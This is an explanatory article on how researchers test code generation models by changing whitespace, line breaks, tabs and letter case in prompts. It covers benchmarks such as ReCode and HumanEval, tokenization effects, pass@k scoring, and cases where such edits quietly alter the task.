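# Whitespace, letter case and line breaks as robustness tests for code generation models

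## What is a layout change, and why test a code model with one?

Code generation models are language models that write computer programs. The model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it one small chunk at a time, choosing each chunk based on all the text before it. The prompt can be a request in plain English or the opening lines of a program for the model to finish.

A layout perturbation is an edit to the whitespace, line breaks or comment style of a prompt that should not change the program's behaviour, such as adding a blank line or replacing four spaces with a tab. A casing perturbation changes upper and lower case, either in the task description or in the names the code uses. Researchers run a model on the original text, called the nominal prompt, and on the edited text, then compare the results. Programming languages ignore most of these changes, so if the model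 solves the task before the edit and fails after it, its answer depended on how the program looked.

### Prompts and unit tests

Here is a short Python function with its description:

```python
import math

def sum_factorials(numbers):
    """Return the sum of the factorials of the numbers.
    >>> sum_factorials([1, 2, 3])
    9
    """
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += math.factorial(n)
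    return total
```

The text between the triple quotes is the docstring. It describes what the function should do, often with an example call and its result. In the usual test, the model receives everything down to the end of the docstring and has to write the four lines below it. This gives researchers very little code whose layout they can change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore also used partial-code prompts in *ReCode*. They added the first half of a correct solution's lines (rounded down) to the prompt and had the model write the rest. For the function above, the model would also see `total = 0` and the `for` line. This resembles ordinary use of a programming assistant, where someone is editing half-written code.

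Researchers check a model's answer with unit tests, which are small checks that run the function on a known input and compare the result with the expected one, such as `assert sum_factorials([]) == 0`. Most of the work on layout uses tasks from two collections, or prompts derived from them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, to measure OpenAI's Codex model. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks from crowdworkers, most with a one-sentence description and each with three tests. Half of the reference solutions are five lines or shorter. Some of the descriptions were ambiguous, and Austin and colleagues checked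 and corrected a subset of 426 tasks by hand. A wrong function can pass all three tests, but at least the same tests are used before and after an edit.

The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems for which one generated solution passes all the tests. To compute the more general pass@k, Chen and colleagues generate n solutions to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k solutions drawn from the n include at least one correct solution. When k = 1, it equals c/n, the fraction of solutions that are correct.

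Running the generated code matters in these tests. An older method graded code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on that measure than right ones. A model given an edited prompt may well write a different program that is just as correct, and text matching would register a change even though a user would notice no difference.

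Researchers also commonly use greedy decoding in layout tests, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same output. With random sampling, two runs on an identical prompt can differ, so the experimenter has to work out how much of a difference is due to the layout change and how much to chance.

### What a compiler reads and what a model reads

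A compiler or interpreter turns source code into something a machine can run. It begins by splitting the text into grammar tokens: names, operators, keywords, numbers and brackets. The example here is a small Java function written in two ways.

```java
static int next(int x) {
    return x+1;
}

static int next(int x){return x + 1;}
```

Both versions produce the same fourteen tokens, from `static` to the closing brace. According to Oracle's *Lexical Structure*, a chapter of the Java specification, the compiler discards spaces, tabs, line ends and comments before it parses anything. They only separate neighbouring tokens. Without the space, the two keywords in `static void` would become a single name, `staticvoid`. So a programmer can add spaces freely between tokens, but cannot delete every space or put one in the middle of a word.

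Python treats spaces inside a line in much the same way. For example, `math. factorial(n)`, with a stray space after the dot, produces the same tokens as `math.factorial(n)`. But spaces at the start of a line can change what the program does. If the last line of the Python function moves four spaces to the right, the `return` is inside the loop, so the function stops after the first number and `sum_factorials([1, 2, 3])` gives 1 instead of 9.

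Python uses indentation to mark blocks of code, as the *Lexical analysis* chapter of its documentation explains. The interpreter compares the whitespace at the start of each line with that of the surrounding block. A deeper line produces an INDENT token, and a shallower line produces a DEDENT token for each level it leaves. These tokens do for Python what braces do for Java. Only the relative depth matters, so a programmer can replace every four-space step with a tab without changing what the program does, as long as the file is consistent. Blank lines produce no token. Names are case-sensitive, so `Total` and `total` are different variables, and a programmer who changes the case of a name has to change it everywhere the name occurs.

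A language model's input is split by a tokenizer into subword tokens, not grammar tokens. Subword tokens are chunks of characters that occurred together often in a large body of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer pieces. It ignores grammar, and a space can change where it splits the text. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. With a space after the dot, the pieces become `.` and ` factorial`, the second of which includes the space. In that example, adding the space changed a model's translation of a program from wrong to right. Letter case has similar effects. The tokenizer of Llama 3, one of Meta's models, splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but `sorted_lst` into two pieces.

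Codex inherited its tokenizer from GPT-3, a model for general text. Chen and colleagues found that whitespace was the largest source of inefficiency when this tokenizer encoded code, so they added special tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths. This cut the number of tokens needed for code by roughly 30 per cent. As a result, a four-space indent and an eight-space indent can be separate tokens that start out as unrelated as any two words, and the model has to learn from examples how they relate.

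### The logic of the test

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is. They can still check the program with metamorphic testing, which means running it on two related inputs and checking that the outputs are related as they should be. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to models of human language as the invariance test. The tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and counts every change of answer as a failure. For models of code, *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) says that outputs should not differ on programs that do the same thing.

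Code generation calls for a looser version, in which the two outputs can differ as long as both pass the tests or both fail them. Because the unit tests check each output separately, the experimenter can also see whether an edit turned a success into a failure or a failure into a success. Wang and colleagues count the latter as "arguably" a lack of robustness too, since a model that solves a problem only when a blank line is added has not fully mastered it.

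These tests assume that the edit is meaning-preserving, that is, it changes neither the task nor the behaviour of the code. In Python, even a small whitespace change can break this assumption, as the misplaced `return` shows, and a model that "fails" on such a prompt has not made a mistake.

One reason to run the test is that programmers differ in their habits, and an assistant that works for people who indent with spaces ought to work for people who use tabs. Wang and colleagues note that an extra space in a line sometimes leads to a completely different program. The other reason is that a pass rate on nominal prompts alone cannot show whether a model relies on what the code does or on the familiar look of tidy files. An edit that makes the file less familiar without changing the problem's difficulty might distinguish the two. It is hard to say how far that inference holds, partly because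 untidy code may be a fair clue to what sort of code comes next.

### Random edits and searched edits

Edits of this kind can be random or adversarial, and results for one type do not carry over to the other. Wang and colleagues use only changes that occur in real coding. Where an edit leaves a choice open, such as where to put a blank line, they choose at random, without looking at how the model responds. In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for an edit that makes the model fail. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) describes one such method, in which the attacker uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, to pick a variable and a new name for it that will make the model predict wrongly.

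Testing with random edits estimates how often an ordinary user would run into trouble. A search checks whether any harmful edit exists, so a model might do well on random edits and still do badly under a search. Wang and colleagues left out search-based attacks because the edits take a lot of computation to find and are hard to keep natural. Their main score still leans somewhat towards the worst case, because they make five versions of each edited prompt and count a problem as solved only if the model gets all five right.

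### Layout edits and structural edits

Layout edits also differ from structural edits, which change the code itself. A structural edit might insert a loop that never runs ("dead code"), turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, replace `a<b` with `b>a`, or rename a variable. The program still does the same thing, but the compiler receives different tokens. A layout edit leaves the tokens the same or nearly the same. Turning a docstring into a comment, for example, changes them slightly because it removes a string that Python stores but the function never uses.

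A failure caused by an added blank line is harder to excuse than one caused by dead code, because dead code gives the model something new and possibly misleading to interpret, while a blank line adds nothing relevant to the task. Changes to the letter case of names fall somewhere between, since they alter the spelling of a grammar token but keep the words in it.

Labels for code edits vary between papers. Wang and colleagues class renamed variables and rewritten loops as "syntax" changes and put layout changes in a separate "format" group. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) classes both reformatting and renaming as "syntactic" and reserves "structural" for changes such as reordering functions. Anyone comparing figures across papers therefore has to check which edits were tested.

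### Where the practice came from

Robustness tests of this type started with ordinary text. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) showed that both artificial and real spelling mistakes harm translation. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) confirmed that real mistakes lower translation quality a good deal, and found that training on artificial ones recovered between a fifth and a half of the loss, depending on the language. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines, the output of five sentiment analysis systems changed in 3.8 to 10.4 per cent of cases.

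Tests on code came next, using models that classify or label programs. Rabin and colleagues studied three that predict the name of a Java method from its body. In one case, renaming a variable from `other` to `var0` changed the prediction from the correct `compareTo` to `getCount`. All six of their edits were renamings or structural changes, and none changed the layout. Layout edits would have been pointless because the models worked from syntax trees, or from graphs of how data and control flow through a program. A parser discards spacing before it builds such a tree, so a blank line could never have reached the models. Layout became worth testing only once models began to take source code as raw text.

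Early tests of models that write code also had gaps. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on DeepMind's system for programming contests, includes a short appendix on altered problem descriptions. It scores the system on ten submissions chosen from 1,024 attempts, a setting that Wang and colleagues call unrealistic and that makes a failure on any single attempt hard to see. *CCTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) edited the code in prompts for eight completion systems, including GitHub Copilot, and flagged 33,540 of 182,464 inputs as triggers of suspect output. Its edits also consisted of renaming, rewritten expressions and inserted statements, with no changes to layout. It ran no unit tests and treated an output as suspect if its text looked unlike the outputs for other versions of the same prompt. This method catches erratic behaviour, but it can also flag a correct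 program written in an unusual way.

*ReCode*, from December 2022, was the first broad robustness benchmark for code generation. It applies more than 30 kinds of edits to docstrings, function names, code syntax and code format, and checks every answer by running it. Much of the other code generation work reviewed in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) instead changed the wording of the task description, for example by swapping in synonyms. *SemRep* (2026), which trains models on equivalent versions of the same code, still uses *ReCode*'s format edits to test whether the training made the models more robust.

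## Which layout and casing changes do the tests make?

The edits are easiest to follow on one function. Here is `sum_factorials` again as a partial-code prompt, with the description and the first two of the solution's four lines:

```python
import math

def sum_factorials(numbers):
    """Return the sum of the factorials of the numbers.
    >>> sum_factorials([1, 2, 3])
    9
    """
    total = 0
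    for n in numbers:
```

The model has to write the other two lines. In the examples below, ⏎ marks an added empty line and → marks a tab.

### Six edits to the format

Wang and colleagues define six format edits and apply them one at a time. Three of them add blank lines. In one, the experimenters pick the positions at random, which could give:

```text
    total = 0
⏎
    for n in numbers:
```

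The other two put the empty line in a fixed place, either between the docstring and the code:

```text
    """
⏎
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
```

or at the very end of the prompt:

```text
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
⏎
```

This last blank line sits where the model starts writing. Programmers often leave a blank line after a finished statement but rarely between a `for` line and the body of its loop, so how odd it looks varies by problem. Which of the two the prompt ends on depends only on where the halfway point of the solution falls.

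The fourth edit replaces indents made of spaces with tabs. If the code already uses tabs, it replaces each tab with four spaces.

```text
def sum_factorials(numbers):
→"""Return the sum of the factorials of the numbers.
→>>> sum_factorials([1, 2, 3])
→9
→"""
→total = 0
→for n in numbers:
```

The paper's main text describes this replacement as random, while the appendix calls it deterministic. The appendix is probably right, because if each line were changed at random, some lines of a block would start with a tab and others with spaces, and the file would not run in Python. The size of the edit also varies between problems, because some MBPP solutions indent by one space and others by four.

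For the fifth edit, Wang and colleagues take the longest line of the partial code and split it in the middle. Here that is the `for` line:

```python
    total = 0
    for n in \
    numbers:
```

In Python, the backslash continues the statement on the next line. It is unnecessary inside brackets, but here a line break without it would be a syntax error.

The sixth edit turns the docstring into comments, or comments into a docstring:

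```python
def sum_factorials(numbers):
    # Return the sum of the factorials of the numbers.
    # >>> sum_factorials([1, 2, 3])
    # 9
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
```

If the appendix is right about tabs, only the format edit that inserts blank lines at random positions involves chance. Wang and colleagues make five versions of each prompt for that edit, using different random seeds. They make one version for each of the other five format edits, since a second would be identical. Each problem therefore has ten edited prompts, half of them from the blank-line edit.

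### Capitals and spaces in the description

Wang and colleagues also edit the English description and the function's name, but for these edits they use the ordinary prompt, without the partial code. In the dataset card for the edited HumanEval prompts on Hugging Face, only the format and syntax edits have a field for the partial solution. The two groups of edits therefore start from different nominal prompts, and a model given half the solution has an easier task.

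The tests use ten docstring edits, all adapted from NL-Augmenter, a public library of ways to alter text. Most change the wording or add typing errors, but one changes letter case and another changes spaces.

The case edit turns each letter into a capital with probability 0.35. Applied to the first line of the docstring, it might give:

```text
RetUrN The sUm of tHe fActOriaLS oF thE numbers.
```

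Before editing a description, Wang and colleagues parse the prompt together with its reference solution, collect the names of functions, variables and types, and leave those words unchanged. For example, the word "numbers" stays in lower case because it is also the name of a variable. Without this step, a description that refers to a variable `a` might refer to `A` instead.

The rate of 0.35 is the library's default. Wang and colleagues kept it because most human annotators rated the naturalness of text altered at this rate as 0.5, on a scale from 0 (not natural) to 1 (natural). A 0.5 meant that the text could appear in practice but rarely would, which is a lenient standard for an edit meant to resemble everyday typing. For typing errors, they altered each character with a probability of only 0.05 to keep the text natural.

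The spacing edit adds a space with probability 0.1 and removes one with probability 0.05, at random places in the docstring. For example:

```text
Return the s um of thefactorials of the numbers.
```

A stray space in English text splits a word, and a missing space joins two words, so the reader has to work out the intended words. An extra space between grammar tokens doesn't cause this problem.

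Two of the edits to function names are casing perturbations. The first switches between two ways of joining words: snake_case, which uses underscores, and camelCase, which uses capitals. It turns `sum_factorials` into `sumFactorials` and involves no chance. A name that is a single word, such as `intersperse` in HumanEval, has nothing to convert. The second edit capitalises random letters, again with probability 0.35, and might produce `sUm_facToRiAls`. In both cases Wang and colleagues also change the name wherever else it occurs in the prompt, so the example call in the docstring still matches:

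```python
def sumFactorials(numbers):
    """Return the sum of the factorials of the numbers.
    >>> sumFactorials([1, 2, 3])
    9
    """
```

Random edits make experiments hard to compare, because two teams that follow the same procedure will get different prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore published a standard set of edited prompts for HumanEval and MBPP alongside their code. Each entry in the HumanEval set records the name of the edit and the seed. The code can also apply the same edits to other datasets, with new random choices.

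### Spaces between grammar tokens

Li and colleagues wrote 24 rules to change how a tokenizer splits a program while leaving its grammar tokens in place, or at most respelling names. Each rule is deterministic and applies everywhere it fits. They test one rule at a time.

They also give the model whole programs to repair, translate between Java and Python, or describe in words. The edits can therefore touch every line of a program, not just the first half. To score a description, they ask the model to write code from it and then test that code. There are 1,546 of these inputs, 774 in Java and 772 in Python.

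Six of the rules, N1 to N6, change the case of names. N1, N2 and N3 start from camelCase names in Java, and N4, N5 and N6 from snake_case names in Python. Applied to the name of the example function, they give:

| Rule | Language | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Java | camelCase to snake_case | `sumFactorials` → `sum_factorials` |
| N2 | Java | camelCase to PascalCase | `sumFactorials` → `SumFactorials` |
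| N3 | Java | camelCase to SCREAMING_CASE | `sumFactorials` → `SUM_FACTORIALS` |
| N4 | Python | snake_case to camelCase | `sum_factorials` → `sumFactorials` |
| N5 | Python | snake_case to PascalCase | `sum_factorials` → `SumFactorials` |
| N6 | Python | snake_case to SCREAMING_CASE | `sum_factorials` → `SUM_FACTORIALS` |

Programmers in both languages use PascalCase for classes and SCREAMING_CASE for constants. N2 and N5 therefore make a function look like a class, and N3 and N6 make it look like a constant. The casing makes no difference to the compiler, but it might briefly mislead a human reader.

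The rules only affect names with two or more words, so `total`, `numbers` and `n` stay as they are. Li and colleagues also leave alone any name that the program imports or calls from elsewhere, because the new spelling would not match the library's. In Java they skip methods marked `@Override`, whose names must match a method in a parent class. When a renamed function appears in the HumanEval tests, they rename it there too.

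The Java version of HumanEval had kept its Python-style names, so Li and colleagues first converted the names in the nominal prompts to camelCase. Otherwise the "unedited" Java programs would already have broken Java's naming conventions, and N1 would have had no camelCase names to change.

The other eighteen rules, S1 to S18, put exactly one space between two neighbouring grammar tokens, at least one of which is an operator. Operators here include brackets, dots and colons. There are too many possible pairs to test them all, so Li and colleagues took the ten most frequent in their benchmarks for each language. Four pairs are on both lists, which leaves sixteen rules. The other two, S17 and S18, are "wildcard" rules that cover many pairs at once.

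| Rule | Language | Space goes between | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Python | operator and minus sign | `[::-1]` → `[:: -1]` |
| S2 | Python | operator and `[` | `f(x)[2:]` → `f(x) [2:]` |
| S3 | Java | `)` and `.` | `s.trim().length()` → `s.trim() .length()` |
| S4 | Python | `]` and `)` | `len(x[1:])` → `len(x[1:] )` |
| S5 | Python | operator and `]` | `x[1:]` → `x[1: ]` |
| S6 | Java | operator and `(` | `!(a)` → `! (a)` |
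| S7 | Python | `[` and name | `[vowels]` → `[ vowels]` |
| S8 | Java | `++` and `)` | `i++)` → `i++ )` |
| S9 | Java | `.` and `*` | `java.util.*` → `java.util. *` |
| S10 | Python | `)` and `:` | `main():` → `main() :` |
| S11 | Java | `)` and `;` | `run();` → `run() ;` |
| S12 | Java | operator and `;` | `i++;` → `i++ ;` |
| S13 | both | `)` and `)` | `f(g(x))` → `f(g(x) )` |
| S14 | both | `(` and `)` | `main()` → `main( )` |
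| S15 | both | `.` and name | `.factorial` → `. factorial` |
| S16 | both | `(` and name | `(n)` → `( n)` |
| S17 | both | operator and name | `i+len(s)` → `i+ len( s)` |
| S18 | both | operator and name or operator | `(n):` → `( n) :` |

In the complete version of the example function, S15 changes a single place. The line `total += math.factorial(n)` becomes `total += math. factorial(n)`, as in the earlier tokenizer example. S18 changes four places:

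```python
def sum_factorials( numbers) :
    """Return the sum of the factorials of the numbers.
    >>> sum_factorials([1, 2, 3])
    9
    """
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += math. factorial( n)
    return total
```

S18 might add hundreds of spaces to a long program, while a rule like S9 adds one or two. Because these rules differ in how many spaces they add as well as what kind, a bigger effect from S18 wouldn't show that its kind of space is more harmful.

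Some rules leave a given program unchanged. The naming rules changed the input in about 2,240 of 4,638 combinations of rule and program, a little under half. The spacing rules did so in 12,804 of 18,552, or 69 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore calculate sensitivity only from the inputs that a rule changed.

### The same edits in other languages

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) adapted the six format edits to Java, C++ and JavaScript, where indentation is not part of the grammar. Here is the example function in Java, assuming that a `factorial` method exists elsewhere in the class:

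```java
static int sumFactorials(int[] numbers) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int n : numbers) {
        total += factorial(n);
    }
    return total;
}
```

Splitting a line is simpler in these languages, since a statement can run on to the next line without a backslash:

```java
    for (int n
    : numbers) {
```

Wang and colleagues described the tab edit as suited to languages like Python, in which indentation matters, but Rabbi and colleagues use it in all three of their languages. Java has no docstrings, so its comments need a different edit. For this case, Wang and colleagues had already suggested switching between `/* ... */` and `//` comments.

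Case conversion also depends on the language. Snake_case names are normal in Python but not in Java, so the conversion that departs from normal style differs between the two. Rabbi and colleagues choose the direction for each language, though their text and tables are inconsistent about JavaScript. They use a separate list of protected keywords for each language when they edit descriptions, and make five versions per edit.

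### Removing the layout altogether

All the edits so far leave most of a file's layout unchanged. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, instead deleted every space, indent and line break that the grammar doesn't require. They did this to reduce cost, because companies that sell access to language models charge by the subword token, and layout uses up tokens. As in the other tests, they checked whether a model could still solve the task after the change.

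The Java function above shrinks to a single line:

```java
static int sumFactorials(int[]numbers){int total=0;for(int n:numbers){total+=factorial(n);}return total;}
```

The spaces in `static int sumFactorials` have to stay. In C++ and C#, Pan and colleagues also keep the line breaks around preprocessor directives, instructions such as `#include <vector>` that need their own line. They leave comments alone. When they stripped a short Java program that prints a greeting and a sum, the token count fell from 60 to 47 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

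In Python they can only remove spaces within a line:

```python
def sum_factorials(numbers):
    total=0
    for n in numbers:
        total+=math.factorial(n)
    return total
```

This makes the "unformatted" condition much milder in Python than in the other three languages. The Python function still looks like ordinary, slightly cramped code, while the Java function looks like code minified for the web.

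Pan and colleagues use another kind of prompt, called fill-in-the-middle. It gives the model a problem description and a program with a gap, and the model has to write the missing part. The code on both sides of the gap is in the same style.

Pan and colleagues' nominal prompts are tidier than those in the other tests. They first reformatted every program to a published style guide (PEP 8 for Python and Google's guides for Java, C++ and C#), which raised the token count by 1.15 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark code as it was, including its one-space indents. Pan and colleagues therefore compare one consistent style with another, whereas a blank line or a split line in the older tests departs from the style of the rest of the file.

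In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues removed the spaces, the indents or the line breaks, one at a time. They did this for Java, C++ and C# only, because Python has just one element to remove. The resulting files have layouts that people seldom write, such as normal line breaks with no indentation.

| Edit | What it touches | Languages | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines at random positions | partial code | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript | Wang and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues |
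| Blank line after the docstring | start of the partial code | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript | Wang and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues |
| Blank line after the partial code | end of the prompt | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript | Wang and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues |
| Tabs for spaces, or four spaces for tabs | indents | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript | Wang and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues |
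| Longest line split in two | one line of the partial code | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript | Wang and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues |
| Docstring to comments, or change of comment style | description | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript | Wang and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues |
| Random capitals (0.35) | words of the description | Python | Wang and colleagues |
| Spaces added (0.1) or removed (0.05) | words of the description | Python | Wang and colleagues |
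| Switch between snake_case and camelCase | function name | Python, Java, C++, JavaScript | Wang and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues |
| Random capitals (0.35) | function name | Python | Wang and colleagues |
| Change of case style (N1 to N6) | names of two or more words | Java, Python | Li and colleagues |
| One space between grammar tokens (S1 to S18) | every matching pair in the program | Java, Python | Li and colleagues |
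| All optional spaces, indents and line breaks removed | whole program | Java, C++, C# | Pan and colleagues |
| All optional spaces removed | whole program | Python | Pan and colleagues |
| Only spaces, only indents or only line breaks removed | whole program | Java, C++, C# | Pan and colleagues |

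## When does a layout change alter the task after all?

Most of the edits in the table don't change the program's behaviour. The exceptions usually come from a rule specific to one language, or from a prompt that is valid on its own but conflicts with the code the model adds.

### Tabs in the prompt, spaces in the answer

Replacing spaces with tabs gives a valid and fairly ordinary Python file. According to Astral's *mixed-spaces-and-tabs (E101)*, the description of a rule in a Python style checker, indenting with tabs only is the second most popular method after spaces only, and programmers should never mix the two. But a model may well mix them. Suppose it gets the loop body of the example function right but indents it with eight spaces, as it would in most Python files:

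```text
→total = 0
→for n in numbers:
        total += math.factorial(n)
```

To compare the depth of these lines, Python converts the tabs to columns. According to the Python documentation, a tab moves the text to the next multiple of eight. By that count the last line is level with the `for`, but if a tab counted as four spaces, the line would be inside the loop. When the meaning depends on the width of a tab, Python raises a TabError and runs nothing in the file. The answer then fails every unit test, although the algorithm is correct.

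Some mixtures of tabs and spaces are legal. A tab followed by four spaces is deeper than a single tab at any tab width, so the model could have indented the loop body that way. It could also have used two tabs, like the rest of the file.

It is debatable whether the model made a mistake here. The tabs are visible in the prompt, and a programmer who accepted the suggestion in a tab-indented file would get the same error, so the failure is real. But the model failed to copy the indentation, and in a pass rate this looks the same as failing to solve the problem. Nominal prompts with four-space indentation don't cause this error because the model usually indents by four spaces too. The MBPP solutions that indent by one space might cause a similar failure, since a model that reverts to four spaces can produce a file that won't run.

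The instructions published with Wang and colleagues' code explain how to create the edited prompts, run a model on them under Python 3.8 and summarise the scores, but they include no step for matching the answer's indentation to the prompt's. An option prints each edited prompt with the model's completion, so an experimenter can look for TabErrors by hand. Recording the error type for every failed answer would be easier, since only indentation can cause a TabError.

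### Line breaks that count

The backslash that continues a Python statement has to be the last character on its line. A space or a comment after it is a syntax error. The break also has to avoid quoted text. Here is a line that someone has split in the middle of a message:

```python
    return "no factorials \
    found"
```

This runs, but the four spaces before `found` are now part of the message, so a test that compares the text exactly will fail. A blank line added inside a triple-quoted string also becomes part of the string.

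Rabbi and colleagues split lines without a backslash in Java, C++ and JavaScript. This is mostly safe, but JavaScript has a well-known exception:

```javascript
return
    total;
```

If a line break separates `return` from `total`, JavaScript treats the `return` as a complete statement, so the function returns `undefined` and never reaches `total`. A split in the middle of the longest line will rarely fall right after `return`, but splitting lines at random positions would eventually produce this case.

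In C and C++, a preprocessor directive ends with its line, so splitting one across lines does need a backslash. `#define SQUARE(x) ((x)*(x))` defines a macro that takes an argument, but adding a space before the first bracket makes `SQUARE` stand for all the text that follows. In all three languages, removing the line break after a `//` comment makes the next line of code part of the comment.

Older languages can have quite different layout rules. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) tested a system that translates COBOL, a business language still common in banks and government, into Java. COBOL distinguishes only two depths of indentation, one of 7 to 10 leading spaces and one of 11 or more. Moving a line from 12 spaces to 15 therefore has no effect, whereas in Python it could change or break the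 program. But COBOL's older "fixed" format limits lines to 72 characters, and a longer line continues on the next with a special marker. Blank lines are not allowed within these continued lines, so Ackerman and colleagues had to avoid inserting them there.

### Edits that bring other changes with them

Software that makes one change can easily make others. To put COBOL names in capitals, Ackerman and colleagues first have to parse the program, and for that they convert it from the fixed format to a "free" one. This joins continued lines, and the conversion back splits them at standard positions, which may not be where the programmer split them. Converting back and forth can also leave an extra space after a comma at the end of a line. A test meant to change only letter case then also changes line breaks and spaces. Ackerman and colleagues edit the original text directly when no parsing is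 needed, but they judged it too cumbersome to undo the side effects in the other cases.

The examples printed in *ReCode* have a similar discrepancy. The baseline program contains the line `if s[i] == ch:`, but the version with comments in place of a docstring has `if (s[i] == ch):`, and the added brackets are unrelated to the comments. This may just be a slip in preparing the illustrations, but a line-by-line comparison of the two prompts takes almost no effort and would catch such differences in the real data.

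### Letter case in names and in quoted text

COBOL ignores the case of names, so Ackerman and colleagues can capitalise them freely as long as they leave quoted text alone. In Python and Java, the same edit needs the precautions that Li and colleagues took, such as leaving library names unchanged.

Two rarer problems need separate checks. If a program contains both `max_value` and `maxValue`, converting one naming style to the other merges the two variables. A program can also refer to a name through a string, as in `getattr(item, "max_value")`, which a tool that renames only identifier tokens would miss.

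Randomly capitalizing letters in a task description can change the task, because the description may contain text that the function must reproduce exactly. If it asks for the answer "Yes" or "No", an edited version might ask for "YeS", and a model that follows the instruction exactly fails the test. The list of protected words that Wang and colleagues describe does not include quoted text. An example call in the docstring may still give the right spelling, in which case the prompt contains two conflicting spellings and the model's output can match only one.

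The protection could also help the model slightly, because some of the protected names come from the reference solution, which the model is not supposed to see. If a sentence is full of stray capitals, a word without any may be a variable name from that solution.

### Changes that matter to a reader

Python's built-in `help` command displays a function's docstring. Converting the docstring to comments makes its text unavailable at run time, so a program that reads its own documentation would behave differently. Unit tests for a function like `sum_factorials` don't use the docstring, so the two versions are equivalent for those tests.

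A blank line after unfinished code is harder to classify. Python ignores it in a file, but in the interactive interpreter an entirely blank line ends a multi-line statement, according to the Python documentation. Programmers also rarely leave a blank line below a `for` line, so a reader who finds one there may wonder whether the author changed plans, even though the loop still needs a body.

One of the failures shown by Wang and colleagues is of this kind. The task is to square the list entries at some positions, cube those at others, leave the rest unchanged and add everything up. The prompt ends after the branch that squares. CodeGen-16B-mono, a model with 16 billion parameters trained mainly on Python, completed the original prompt correctly by adding a branch for cubing and a final branch for the unchanged entries. When the prompt ended with a blank line, the model wrote the cubing branch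 but not the final one, so the sum left out the unchanged entries.

The model continued with an `elif`, which is only possible while the `if` is still open, and made its mistake two lines later. This doesn't fit well with the obvious explanation, that the model treated the blank line as the end of the block. The description also still specified what to do with the remaining entries, so the correct answer was the same whatever the blank line suggested about the author's habits. In that sense, the edit preserved the meaning.

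### What human raters thought

Wang and colleagues asked software engineers who had passed a Python coding interview to judge the edits. Five engineers compared each of 150 edited prompts (50 from HumanEval and 100 from MBPP) with its original, scoring the pair 1 if the meaning was exactly preserved, 0.5 if it had changed slightly and 0 if it had changed totally. The average was 0.92 for both collections, which could result from 16 per cent "slightly changed" ratings, 8 per cent "totally changed" ratings, or a mix of the two. For 90 per cent of the pairs, at least three of the five engineers chose "exactly preserved".

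The engineers also rated how natural single prompts looked, with edited and original ones shuffled together.

| Rating | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Naturalness, original prompts | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Naturalness, edited prompts | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in naturalness mainly to typing errors and random capitals.

These averages cover every kind of edit in the benchmark, including synonyms, misspellings and dead code. With 150 pairs and about 30 kinds of edit, there were perhaps five pairs for each, so the pooled 0.92 doesn't show how well a tab or a blank line preserves meaning. Those edits most likely do better than the average, since a blank line can't change the meaning of a sentence as easily as a synonym can. The raters also saw only the prompts, so they couldn't notice a problem like the TabError, which appears only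 after the model has written its part of the code.

How far the raters agreed is a separate matter. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Wang and colleagues measured agreement among five raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for the naturalness of edited prompts. Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but on the commonly used scale moderate starts at 0.41, so agreement on naturalness was only "fair". They point out that programmers' tastes in code differ.

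Rabbi and colleagues had two people rate 300 pairs and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. All nine values lie between 0.06 and 0.29. None reaches the moderate range, and the lowest is barely above chance, although they describe the agreement as "fair to moderate".

A low kappa can be misleading, though, when nearly every item deserves the same rating. Suppose two raters each answer "preserved" for 92 per cent of the pairs. By chance alone they would agree on about 85 per cent (0.92² + 0.08²). If they agree on 88 per cent, kappa is only about 0.18. The low values therefore don't show that the edits changed the meaning, but they do make the ratings an unreliable way to identify the pairs where it changed.

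### Scores that ignore what the edit changed

Wang and colleagues also measured how similar the edited code was to the original, using two components of the CodeBLEU score. The syntax component compares the trees that a parser builds from the code, and the dataflow component compares how values pass between variables. Both range from 0 to 1.

The tab edit, the line split and the three blank-line edits all scored 1.00 for both syntax and dataflow on HumanEval and MBPP. The sixth format edit, which changed the docstring to comments, also scored 1.00 for dataflow but only 0.84 (HumanEval) and 0.76 (MBPP) for syntax, because the syntax tree includes docstrings but not comments.

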